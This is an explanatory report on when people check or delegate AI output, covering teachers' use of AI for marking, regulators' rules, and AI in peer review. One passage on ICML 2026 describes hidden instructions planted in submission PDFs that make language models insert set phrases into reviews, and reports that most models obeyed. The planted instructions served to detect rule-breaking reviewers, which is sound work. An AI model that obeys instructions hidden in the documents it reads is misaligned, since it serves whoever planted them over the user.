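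In a survey of 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that greater confidence in generative AI was associated with less self-reported effort in critical thinking. Celik and Al-Hashimi, who cite the result, caution that it does not establish a lasting loss of skill. Nor does it establish that the workers were careless, since checking the AI less is sensible if someone has good reason to think it is nearly always right about a task. The result would be more worrying if people's confidence were unrelated to the AI's accuracy, but a survey of attitudes and effort cannot show whether the two are related.

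Fan and Liu surveyed 313 university students in China and interviewed 18 students. Of those surveyed, 91.6% agreed that they verify AI outputs. When asked how their skills had changed, 89.1% said they had become more efficient at tasks with AI, but only 74.4% said they had become better at judging whether its outputs were accurate.

The two questions about skills are easier to compare with each other than with the question about checking. A student who could already judge outputs well might report little improvement. Even so, the gap suggests that checking is different from knowing how to check, and some students said so directly in interviews. One student consulted authoritative sources for data and citations but admitted, "my judgment is not yet that strong."

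The 91.6% is not directly comparable with the 63 of 199 people in the experiment who never opened a page outside the AI tools. The groups and tasks were different, and a student might check an output without opening another page, such as by redoing a calculation on paper. The questionnaire also does not show what share of outputs students check, because someone who checks one a month could truthfully agree that she verifies AI outputs.

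Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Among those who had encountered unreliable or locally irrelevant outputs, 91.5% said they verified what AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. This fits the idea that people check more when they expect more errors, but it could also be that people who check more find more errors to report.

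Expensive mobile data, slow connections and a shortage of local reference sources all make checking harder in these countries. Yet problems with data costs, connections and devices had little or no relationship with whether people said they verified outputs, even though people with such problems would be expected to check less. The survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a relationship, as most respondents reported at least some checking.

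### Expertise and time pressure

Experts can usually check AI output faster than novices and catch more errors. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. The length of the output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A single sentence may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may judge a long text on a familiar subject fairly quickly.

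Even a careful check may achieve little if the person doing it doesn't know the subject. One student interviewed by Fan and Liu had accepted a wrong answer about an unfamiliar area of tax law, and concluded afterwards that judging AI outputs depended on understanding the field. For that student, *d* may be close to zero. Spending longer on the check wouldn't catch many more mistakes, so it may be more sensible to ask somebody who knows tax law.

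Expertise also makes it easier to do the work without AI, so experts do not always have more reason to delegate and check. The people who gain most from delegating are often the least able to judge the result. An experienced teacher may write a good comment in the time it takes to read and correct an AI draft. A new teacher would save more time by using the draft but is less likely to notice what is wrong with it.

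People can feel familiar with a subject without having expertise in it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a question's topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. They may have recognised the popular but mistaken answer and taken that as confirmation. People who rated their knowledge of AI and chatbots more highly did better when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing how these systems fail may help even someone who knows little about the subject, perhaps because fluent answers impress her less.

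Time pressure makes each minute more valuable, whether a person spends it checking the AI's work or doing the work themselves. For a teacher marking at midnight, a minute might be worth three ordinary ones, but a wrong mark would do the pupil as much harm as at any other time.

| Essay mark at midnight | Accept | Check | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable standard | **40** | 68 | 65 |
| Clear rubric | 40 | **22** | 65 |

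Without a rubric, she would have marked the essay herself in the afternoon, but at midnight her best choice is to accept the AI's mark, even though the AI's accuracy and the stakes are the same. With a rubric, checking the AI's mark is still the best choice at midnight, unless haste makes her miss more than about 55% of the errors. Easy checks are therefore most useful when people are busiest, because they may be the only checks people still make.

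Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians did not have time to study explanations of an AI tool's predictions for individual patients. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Experts can do this validation once for all users, before doctors rely on the tool. The results give doctors a better estimate of how often the tool is wrong, but don't show whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

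### Checks put off until later

People often postpone checking an output and carry on with their work. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for the checking still needed before someone can rely on a claim, method or result. An output with verification debt may be correct, but nobody has yet established enough reason to rely on it.

On this account, a debt begins when someone uses an unchecked idea in a later claim or decision, not when they merely put off checking it. A researcher can collect twenty ideas from a chatbot and leave them all unchecked without creating a debt, as long as she treats them only as ideas. She creates one when she designs an experiment around one of them. If the idea is wrong, the experiment is wrong too, and so may be anything that depends on the experiment.

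A reasonable decision not to check an output can become a bad one when the output is reused. Suppose a product manager accepts a routine summary containing a sales figure because a mistake would waste only 10 minutes of her time. A month later, the same figure supports a budget and two other reports, and a mistake would waste 200 minutes. The expected loss from not checking has risen from 1 minute to 20, while a check would still take only about 7. She has had no occasion to notice this change, because she never had to decide again whether to accept the figure.

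Waiting can also make checking take longer, because sources and assumptions become harder to trace and people may forget which statements came from evidence and which came from the AI. If the product manager now needed 15 minutes to trace the figure, checking would take 17 minutes in all, hardly less than the time lost by leaving it unchecked. She may also have repeated the figure so often that it feels like something she knows.

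Someone else may have to do the checking that was left undone, as when colleagues in the Microsoft study passed on AI-written text without revising it. The recipient probably needs longer to check the text, because she hasn't seen the prompt and doesn't know which parts came from AI.

AI can also produce work faster than any group of people can check it. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe how OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts while mathematicians were still working through the long proof it had announced a month earlier. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. Better models can help check such work, but they may also produce more of it and take researchers into subjects they know less well.

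People may start accepting AI outputs unchecked when they see their colleagues do so. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it. When they only learned from one another's experiences, their views of the AI became more alike, but overreliance stayed at about 0.30 on the simulation's scale. When seeing others skip the check also made skipping it more attractive, overreliance rose to about 0.51. Making other people's checks visible could reverse the effect.

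No real people took part, and the second result follows fairly directly from the assumption that people copy one another. But unlike the simple cost comparison, the simulation accounts for what people learn about the AI by checking. In Biswas's model, a person learns how good an answer was only by checking it, and an unchecked answer tends to leave too favourable an impression. Someone who stops checking because the AI seems reliable therefore loses her best way of finding out that it isn't. An occasional check can be worthwhile even when the output being checked would not justify it on its own.

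Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that research would come to a halt if scientists tried to check everything. They recommend setting "decision gates", points at which a named person must either check the claims that the next step depends on or openly accept the risk of leaving them unchecked. To make this possible, they propose a shared map of each research project that records where every important claim came from, what depends on it and whether anyone has checked it. AI could help maintain the map, but people would also have to check that the map was accurate.

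## Grading and feedback on students' work

Some teachers let AI write quizzes but refuse to let it mark them, even when an answer key would make the marks easy to check. The effort of checking explains much of what teachers delegate, but their choices also depend on what they think pupils expect of them and on what a mark is for.

### The Punjab interviews

Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. Six of the teachers worked in government schools, five in private schools, one in a charity-run school and one in a vocational institute. Their classes ranged from about six to 70 pupils. The provincial education department had issued no guidance on how teachers should use AI.

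The interviews took place between March and October 2026. The researchers went through 11 tasks with each teacher, such as making a short quiz or drafting report-card comments. They asked whether the teacher would use AI, what form the help would take, how much checking the output would need and whom a mistake would affect. They also described two teachers who used AI for feedback or marking and asked whether the students should be told. One researcher then sorted each teacher's position on 12 types of task into four levels, from no AI to substantial or near-final help. The table shows seven of the tasks and combines the top two levels.

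| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | AI draft or substantial help | Unclear | What teachers checked the output against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Writing quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Textbook |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback on work | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Rubric and their own reading of the work |
| Report-card comments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Knowledge of the pupil |
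| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Knowledge of the pupil |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Their own goals for the class |

Six of the nine teachers with a clear position on feedback accepted AI drafts of it, compared with six of 12 for marking. This difference may not mean that teachers are more willing to delegate feedback, because all four teachers whose position on feedback was unclear worked in government schools, where teachers were generally more cautious. The two government-school teachers with a clear position on feedback both ruled AI out.

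Nine teachers accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or substantial help with them, but eight would not let AI draft the learning objectives, which set out what pupils should learn. The ninth teacher's position was unclear. The teacher in the charity's school let AI propose activities and put them in order, but decided herself what the class should learn.

Nobody accepted AI-drafted objectives, but it isn't clear that anyone turned them down, because the interviewers asked only about using AI to *format* objectives. A teacher asked that question has little reason to mention that AI could write them too.

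### How standard-anchored delegation works

The term standard-anchored delegation comes from Farooq and colleagues, and one government-school computer science teacher's use of AI illustrates it. He asked AI to write a question paper. The prescribed textbook, which determines what the board examination will cover, gave him a standard for judging the questions, and he knew the subject well enough to compare each one with it. He found that only three or four of the twelve questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests, and said that cross-checking turned it from a risk into an asset.

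The teacher kept using the AI even though it got two-thirds of a paper wrong. He could quickly spot and discard a bad question, so the errors did little harm. In terms of the comparison in the previous section, the AI was likely to make errors, but the teacher was also likely to catch them.

Delegation can fail at any of several steps. The teacher has to separate the part of the task she might hand over from the rest, find a standard for that part, and be able to state the standard as well as apply it. Before the final judgement, she can give the AI the standard in advance, check the output against it afterwards, or do both.

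A private-school teacher who ran examinations accepted AI marking only if the request included the full rubric, except for multiple-choice questions. The teacher held to this even when short of time, asking, "if AI isn't able to serve the purpose, what's the point of using it?" This teacher's classes had six to 12 pupils, which may have made that position easier to take. A mathematics teacher with 50 to 70 pupils in a class described losing a month of lessons to duties such as polio campaigns and elections, and thought colleagues who returned to such a backlog would stop considering the effects of using AI.

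Teachers also need to understand a topic before they can check AI output against a textbook. One experienced science teacher used AI to prepare a lesson on an unfamiliar topic, and the lesson failed twice. It worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook, which had been available all along.

The idea fits written standards best, such as textbooks, rubrics and answer keys. Farooq and colleagues extend it to a teacher's knowledge of a particular pupil, because one of the two teachers who accepted AI help with encouragement first told the AI about the pupil's situation. Knowing the situation rules out some messages, such as congratulations on the term for a boy who spent it in hospital, but it doesn't determine which of many kind messages is correct. If anything a teacher knows can count as a standard, the idea could explain almost any decision to delegate.

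According to Farooq and colleagues, teachers want to set learning objectives themselves because they judge the rest of the lesson by them. The researchers acknowledge that a teacher can check objectives against the curriculum, so she could delegate them if being able to check the work were enough. But the teachers' reason concerns who decides what a lesson is for, and it would still apply if checking took no time.

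Farooq and colleagues also expect the pattern to differ where teachers have more freedom over what they teach. Schooling in Pakistan depends heavily on prescribed textbooks and examinations, which gives teachers an unusually firm standard for much of their work.

### Marking that teachers could check but kept

Three government-school teachers ruled out AI for marking quizzes, although the quizzes had answer keys. One considered marking the teacher's own work and expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. Another listed marking among the tasks that had to show the teacher's effort. A fourth teacher would use AI only for limited help with marking, and expected students to think that a teacher who admitted using AI did not work hard.

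Farooq and colleagues conclude from these cases that a standard was necessary but not sufficient for delegation in their sample. If students value a task partly because they see the teacher do it, the teacher may keep it even if it is easy to check. Better rubrics would not change these teachers' minds, but evidence about what students think might.

The study contains very little of that evidence, because the expectations are the teachers' own predictions. The only student interviewed, who attended a private school, cared mostly about whether the teacher had read the work. The student accepted AI wording if it reflected the teacher's own reading and criteria, but not feedback that the teacher had pasted in without reading. This one interview isn't enough to show that the government-school teachers were wrong about their own students.

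Visible effort may also explain less of the difference between schools than it appears to. Four of the five private-school teachers accepted at least AI drafts for marking quizzes, compared with one of the six in government schools. But the gap was about as large for lesson planning (five of five against two of six) and larger for presentations (five of five against none of six). Government-school teachers delegated less of nearly everything. They also had less institutional support for AI, which the researchers rated as a strong theme for four of the private-school teachers and none of the government-school teachers.

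Still, marking does seem to have been a special case. None of the government-school teachers ruled out using AI for lesson planning or presentations, and two of the three who ruled it out for marking let it draft quiz questions. General wariness of AI therefore does not explain why those three ruled it out for marking.

These findings come from what teachers told an interviewer, partly about imagined situations, and nobody observed them at work. The researchers found participants through referrals from institutions and chose them for variety, so the counts describe these 13 people and not Punjab's teachers as a whole. One researcher did all the coding, and the team did not measure whether a second person would have assigned the same levels. The levels "checking" and "a draft the teacher reviews" are similar enough that a second coder might well have classified one or two teachers differently,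 and two teachers are a third of the six who accepted help with marking.

### What university teachers ask Claude to do

Anthropic's 2025 report on educators covers about 74,000 Claude conversations from accounts with university email addresses. The company used an automated filter to find conversations about tasks specific to educators, such as creating a syllabus or grading assignments. The conversations took place over 11 days in late May and early June, according to the US public radio station WYSU (2025).

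Developing curricula made up 57% of these conversations, academic research 13% and assessing students 7%. The report excludes schoolteachers, but the university staff it covers also used AI far more for preparing courses than for marking.

When educators used AI for marking, they often handed over the whole task. Anthropic classed 48.9% of conversations about evaluating students and keeping their records as automation, the second-highest share of any type of task after managing finances and fundraising (65.0%). The share for classroom teaching, which includes creating materials and practice problems, was 22.6%. Anthropic calls the 48.9% concerning and describes it as the figure for grading, but the category also includes record-keeping, so the share for grading alone could be higher or lower.

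Anthropic also surveyed 22 early adopters of AI on the staff of Northeastern University, who rated grading as the task at which AI was least effective. One professor also objected on moral grounds, saying that "students are not paying tuition for the LLM's time, they're paying for my time." The government-school teachers in Punjab might have agreed, although they mostly described how students would react rather than an obligation to them.

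The educators who delegate grading so fully and those who think AI is bad at it are different groups, but the same person could do both. The professor who mentioned tuition had asked a language model to grade papers as an experiment and found the results not good enough. In a log, that experiment would look like delegated grading. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how far Claude's answers affected final grades.

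Many universities finish marking in May or June, so data from 11 days in that period may not represent the whole year. Models may also have become better at marking since 2025. In a Gallup survey that Anthropic cites, teachers reported that AI tools saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week, but it's unclear from that average whether they saved any of that time on marking.

### Quizzes, comments and marks that count

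Marking a multiple-choice quiz doesn't require generative AI, because the answer key determines every mark. Ofqual (2024), the regulator of qualifications in England, does not count computer marking as AI when human experts set the rules and the system cannot depart from them.

Short written answers are harder to mark. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, explains that the marker has to recognise different sentences that mean the same thing. The hardest questions for automated marking are those that students answer in many different ways, including correct ways that nobody predicted. For example, an answer key may give "plants need light to make food", and a pupil may write that a plant in a cupboard starves. The teacher would probably give the mark, but she would be using her knowledge of the subject as well as the key.

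The stakes of a classroom quiz are usually low. If the AI marks a correct answer as wrong, the pupil can complain in the next lesson and the teacher can change the mark.

Formative feedback is meant to help pupils improve and does not count towards a grade, and its errors can be easy to correct. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* describes a product that can review pupils' "exit tickets" (short answers they write at the end of a lesson) at 4pm every school day and adapt the next day's plan. If Claude wrongly concludes that the class has understood fractions, the teacher may find out within minutes of starting the lesson, but she may not notice for weeks if it misjudges one quiet pupil.

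Teachers' comments to pupils can combine assessment with encouragement. In a comment such as "your second paragraph has no evidence, but this is your best essay yet", the teacher can check the first half against the rubric, while the praise depends on knowing the pupil. She could let AI draft the first half and write the second herself. In Punjab, six teachers accepted AI drafts of feedback but only two accepted them for encouragement, so several may already divide their comments roughly this way.

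Teachers in the Punjab study disagreed about whether to tell students that they had used AI. One would always do so, since students recognised AI-written text anyway. Another expected students to dismiss the whole comment as AI-generated and unhelpful, but favoured disclosure for rubric marking, where the teacher could explain the method. Farooq and colleagues suggest that teachers report what they checked and changed, because a bare "AI-generated" label hides their review. This seems sensible and would answer the one student's main concern, but nobody has tested it on students or parents.

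A mistake in a mark that decides whether a pupil moves on can affect which course or job she gets, and she may never discover it. Even a clear standard may leave out something important. One private-school teacher in Punjab used AI to analyse pupils' marks question by question, but would not use a forecast based on those marks to set the grade of a student who had been in hospital. Even if all the marks were correct, the forecast would still have failed the student because the marks did not reflect the illness.

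### What a teacher's review adds to an AI mark

Developers of AI marking often test it by comparing its marks with human ones. Williamson notes that agreement with human markers is not enough to show that the marks are valid, meaning that they reflect what the assessment is supposed to measure. If 90 of 100 pupils deserve to pass a piece of coursework, a system that passes everyone will agree with a perfect teacher 90% of the time but miss all ten pupils who should fail. A system can also agree with human markers because it has copied their faults, such as favouring long essays.

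Agreement also depends on the kind of work. Most research on automated marking covers short answers, which are marked on content, and essays of about 300 words, which are usually marked on the quality of the writing rather than the content. A history teacher can therefore learn little from results for a 300-word English test about whether AI can judge a long essay on the causes of a war. Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each use needs evidence about its own students and types of question.

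A large language model may also give the same essay a different mark the second time. Its stated confidence may not match its accuracy, and even its designers cannot easily explain its marks. Some older automated systems always give the same answer the same mark, and experts can trace how the simplest of them arrived at it. The advantage of a large language model is that it can mark many kinds of task without separate training for each.

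Human markers disagree too, particularly when a task gives students a lot of freedom. This makes it harder for a teacher to decide what to do when her mark differs from the AI's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teachers' marks for an essay have a standard deviation of two marks out of 20 around the mark a large panel would settle on. If the AI's marks vary just as much around that mark, and its errors are unrelated to the teachers', a teacher and the AI will differ by more than three marks on nearly three essays in ten, even though they are equally accurate.

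If the teacher reads the essay, decides on her own mark and averages it with the AI's, the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.4. It stays at 2 if she replaces the AI's mark with her own, and close to 2 if she skims the essay and accepts the AI's mark because it looks reasonable. The improvement comes from combining two independent readings, so a colleague's mark would help just as much. This method also takes her as long as marking without AI.

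A teacher who quickly reviews AI marking can still catch obvious mistakes, such as a mark given to an essay with a missing page or a zero for an unusual answer. She is much less likely to notice a small bias. Williamson reports that some studies have found that AI marking performs differently across demographic groups. If an AI took one mark off every essay by pupils who had recently learned English, each mark might look reasonable on its own, but someone comparing thousands of marks would be more likely to detect the bias.

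Reviewing every mark in a national examination would take a lot of time. In one year, 70,000 markers dealt with 15 million scripts in England, according to figures from Ofqual's then chief regulator in Schools Week's *Ofqual*. Even five minutes per script would take 1.25 million hours, or about 18 hours for each marker. Williamson recognises that it is hard to include human review without losing the time AI was supposed to save. People could instead re-mark a sample of the scripts. Checking one in ten could give a good estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but it would miss about nine in ten of the pupils with wrong marks.

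Another option is for a person to mark first and the AI to look for marks that seem inconsistent. A mistake by the AI then usually leads only to an unnecessary second look, because a mark changes only if the person agrees. The marker also forms a view before seeing the AI's. This saves less time, and its main benefit would be more consistent marking.

### Who may award a mark

In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations, including the exam boards, that AI cannot be the only marker of a student's work for a regulated qualification in England. It explained that its rules require human judgement in marking and that AI marking could be unfair because of bias, mistakes and a lack of transparency. Better AI might eventually resolve the concerns about fairness, but Ofqual would still have to change its rules to allow AI as the only marker. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation,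 points out in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway applies the rule to its assessments even when a school or college does the marking.

In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) said AI was promising for training markers and checking the quality of their work, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its announcement, reposted by BATOD as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged.

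Ofqual's case rests partly on trust. In an article for Tes, a magazine for teachers, it argues that the risk of AI making marking less trustworthy deserves as much attention as the efficiency it promises. The teachers in Punjab who refused to delegate marking wanted students to see that they had made an effort, while Ofqual wants students to be able to challenge their marks. Its chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they received a mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also warned that appeals, in which a student can ask for a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

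The EU's AI Act allows AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes but classes them as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The EU postponed those duties in 2026.

None of the English rules prevent a teacher from using AI as an assistant. In November 2026, a dispute broke out over guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents exam boards, that lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school, called the guidance preposterous. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, he argued that there was no evidence that general chatbots could mark fairly or accurately, that teachers had received no training in marking with them, and that the guidance did not restrict which ones they could use. The JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole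 or primary means of marking and that expert human oversight must remain.

Van Reyk's point about evidence is strong, given Williamson's conclusion that each use needs its own evidence. Van Reyk also asked how teachers could tell pupils not to use AI when they used it themselves, according to *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. This objection is less convincing, because coursework is supposed to show what the pupil can do and loses that purpose if AI writes it, whereas nobody uses the mark to judge the teacher's ability. Participants in the Punjab study made a similar distinction, judging students' use of AI by whether it took away practice the students needed. Pupils may still resent the difference, and a teacher who expects them to value her effort has reason to care about that.

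It is harder to tell when AI has become the primary marker. The guidance clearly allows a teacher to mark a project herself and then ask a chatbot whether she has missed anything, and it clearly rules out copying the chatbot's mark into the register without checking it. Many teachers with thirty projects to mark would do something in between, reading the AI's mark and reasons first and then as much of the project as they had time for. According to Williamson, a key question that regulators have yet to answer is how much human involvement is enough for accountability.

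## Peer review and research assessment

Researchers who use AI in peer review mostly say that it helps them word their comments, and few admit to asking it for a verdict. Some conferences and funders have similar rules, allowing help with wording but not with judgement. They have trouble enforcing these rules because a reviewer who never read the paper can submit a review very similar to that of someone who worked out every criticism herself.

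### Which steps reviewers delegate

A peer reviewer reads a paper that a journal or conference may publish. She summarises it, checks its methods and references, writes comments for the authors, scores it and recommends whether to accept it. Funders ask for similar reviews of grant applications.

According to IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025*, 113 of 348 researchers in the physical sciences (32%) had at some point used AI tools to support them "with the peer review process". The publisher then asked these 113 people how they had used the tools, and they could choose more than one answer.

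| Use of AI | People | Share of the 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the flow and grammar of a completed review | 73 | 65% |
| Summarising or digesting the article | 46 | 41% |
| Translating a review into English | 30 | 27% |
| Turning a simple review or a list of points into a longer review | 15 | 13% |
| Having AI write a review from part of the article | 6 | 5% |
| Having AI write a review from the full article | 6 | 5% |

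So between six and twelve people had asked AI for a whole review, depending on how many ticked both of the last two boxes. The list had no option for scores or recommendations, so we can't tell from the survey how many reviewers asked a chatbot whether to accept a paper. It also had no option for checking methods or references, but some people wrote that they used AI to explain unfamiliar topics or help with the literature.

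*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) gives shares of 77% in China, 65% in Africa, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Because the shares differ so much by region, the overall figure depends heavily on who answers. A single figure for "use" also combines reviewers who use AI to correct their grammar with those who have it write the whole report.

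Machine-learning researchers gave similar answers about what they would delegate. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. About 70% said they were likely to use a language model to polish text they had written. Explaining concepts and searching for related work came next, followed by summarising. Only 224 of the 1,600 people contacted replied, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to reply.

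Authors are less comfortable than reviewers with the use of AI in peer review. In IOP Publishing's survey, 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on a paper they had co-authored, and 42% would be unhappy if the reviewer used it only to "augment" the report.

### How much review text comes from AI

Reviewers may not admit to everything they do, so researchers also estimate AI use from the reviews themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 10.6% for reviewers' use of language models at the 2024 meeting of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. An outside analysis estimated that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were AI-written. AI text was less common in the papers themselves, 9% of which were more than half AI-written, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun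 with AI Peer Review* (2025).

The 21% is far higher than the share of IOP Publishing's respondents who said they had asked AI for a whole review. Some reviewers may be hiding their use of AI, but machine-learning researchers may also use it more than physicists do.

The two figures also measure different things. If a reviewer gives AI a list of her own criticisms and asks it to write them up as full paragraphs, a detector may well class the review as AI-written, although she did all the judging. If she asks AI what is wrong with the paper and puts its answer in her own words, a detector will probably not flag the review. Text-based estimates measure how much of the wording reviewers delegate, which is the step that worries people least.

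Detectors also make mistakes, and ICLR (2026) calls their accuracy "far from perfect". They typically estimate whether a text looks more like known examples of human writing or of AI writing. The conference ran two detectors on its reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, only about reviews that both classed as entirely AI-generated.

With 76,139 reviews, even a small error rate matters. If people wrote 60,000 of them, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human reviews as AI-generated would flag 600. Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to agree would cut this to about six if the two made unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a stiff, formulaic human review.

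### What reviewers may delegate

ICML offered its reviewers two sets of rules in 2026. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for some steps. Authors could require Policy A for their papers. The organisers chose this arrangement because about 40% of the reviewers in their second survey strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the looser rules.

The table compares ICML's Policy B with *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* from UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research.

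| Step | ICML, Policy B | UKRI, grant applications |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining background concepts | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Finding related work | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Summarising the work | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Judging its quality | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Polishing a finished review | Allowed | Allowed, if no part of the application goes into the tool |

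Both rules forbid summarising, the second most common use in IOP Publishing's survey. Agarwal and colleagues say that it conflicts with their aim of keeping human assessment central. A summary can leave out a weakness the reviewer should have noticed. In ICML's example of good practice, reviewers write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and their overall judgement outside the chatbot, then return to it only to polish the result.

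For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever it produced.

Confidentiality is a separate reason for a ban. Reviewers usually see work before its authors have published it, and the company that runs a chatbot may store or train on what reviewers paste into it. NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, told its 2025 reviewers not to share submissions with anyone, including language models. Most publishers also forbid reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to consumer AI tools, according to IOP Publishing.

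These bans would make sense even if AI wrote perfect reviews. Conversely, a system that kept no data would resolve the confidentiality concern but not settle whether the reviewer or the AI should judge the paper. Policy B treats the two questions separately. It lets reviewers put a paper into a tool that does not train on it and limits how long it keeps data, but forbids them to ask the tool what is wrong with the paper.

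Using AI to polish a review can breach confidentiality too. *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, from the computer architecture conference ISCA, points out that a draft review indirectly discloses what is in the paper. ISCA therefore bans AI at every step of reviewing. UKRI allows polishing as long as the application stays out of the tool, but a useful review of a new idea usually has to describe the idea, so the review can still reveal it to the tool.

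### What happened when conferences enforced their rules

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML checked whether reviewers under Policy A had kept their promise. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would submit a review containing them.

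Most of the models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The chance that a particular pair of phrases would be drawn was below one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person inspected every flagged review. This method gives far stronger evidence against an individual than a general detector can.

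The ICML organisers found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it under Policy A. That is about 1% of all ICML reviews, but the share among Policy A reviews must be higher, since the organisers penalised only those. The count is a minimum because the method was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer could avoid detection by removing the instruction or rewriting the text. The method would also miss reviewers who pasted only their own review into a chatbot to correct the grammar, which broke Policy A but is a much less serious kind of delegation.

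ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author who had agreed to review on each paper's behalf had broken the rule. The rejections also affected co-authors who had done nothing wrong. The organisers said they acted because the agreement had been broken, and that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

ICLR instead tried to punish bad reviewing. It asked area chairs to treat the detectors' results as one sign of quality among others, and it removes reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work. This is closer to what authors care about, but it depends on area chairs noticing when a fluent review is shallow. ICML's method worked because Policy A allowed no AI use. Policy B better fits what reviewers want to do, but it is harder to enforce because AI-sounding prose may come from permitted polishing.

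ICLR had a clearer basis for judging invented references in the submitted papers. Software extracted each paper's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a title into English, so area chairs examined the flagged references and the program chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference before ICLR rejected any, and authors could appeal. This is standard-anchored delegation, because people can check whether a cited work exists.

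### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Thakkar and colleagues tested a different division of work, in which the reviewer writes first and the AI comments on the review. They randomly split the papers submitted to ICLR 2025 into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. They selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for feedback and used the rest as a control group.

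An hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper, but not the reviewer's scores. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two language models drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed wrong or petty ones, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The system did not send feedback that failed a set of automatic tests. Reviewers knew the suggestions came from AI and could ignore them.

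| Outcome | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer updated the review | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average increase in length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewer changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewer changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Paper accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% (no significant difference) |

The 26.6% leaves out selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. Counting them as not updated lowers the figure to about 22%, still more than twice the control group's. But the control group received no message, so part of the effect may have come from being reminded to reread the review. Sending another group a standard note asking them to reread their reviews would have shown how much the AI's suggestions added.

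The revised reviews were probably better. Two AI researchers compared 100 original reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. They also cite earlier work showing that a review's length biases people who judge its quality, and reviewers who revised their reviews lengthened them by 80 words on average.

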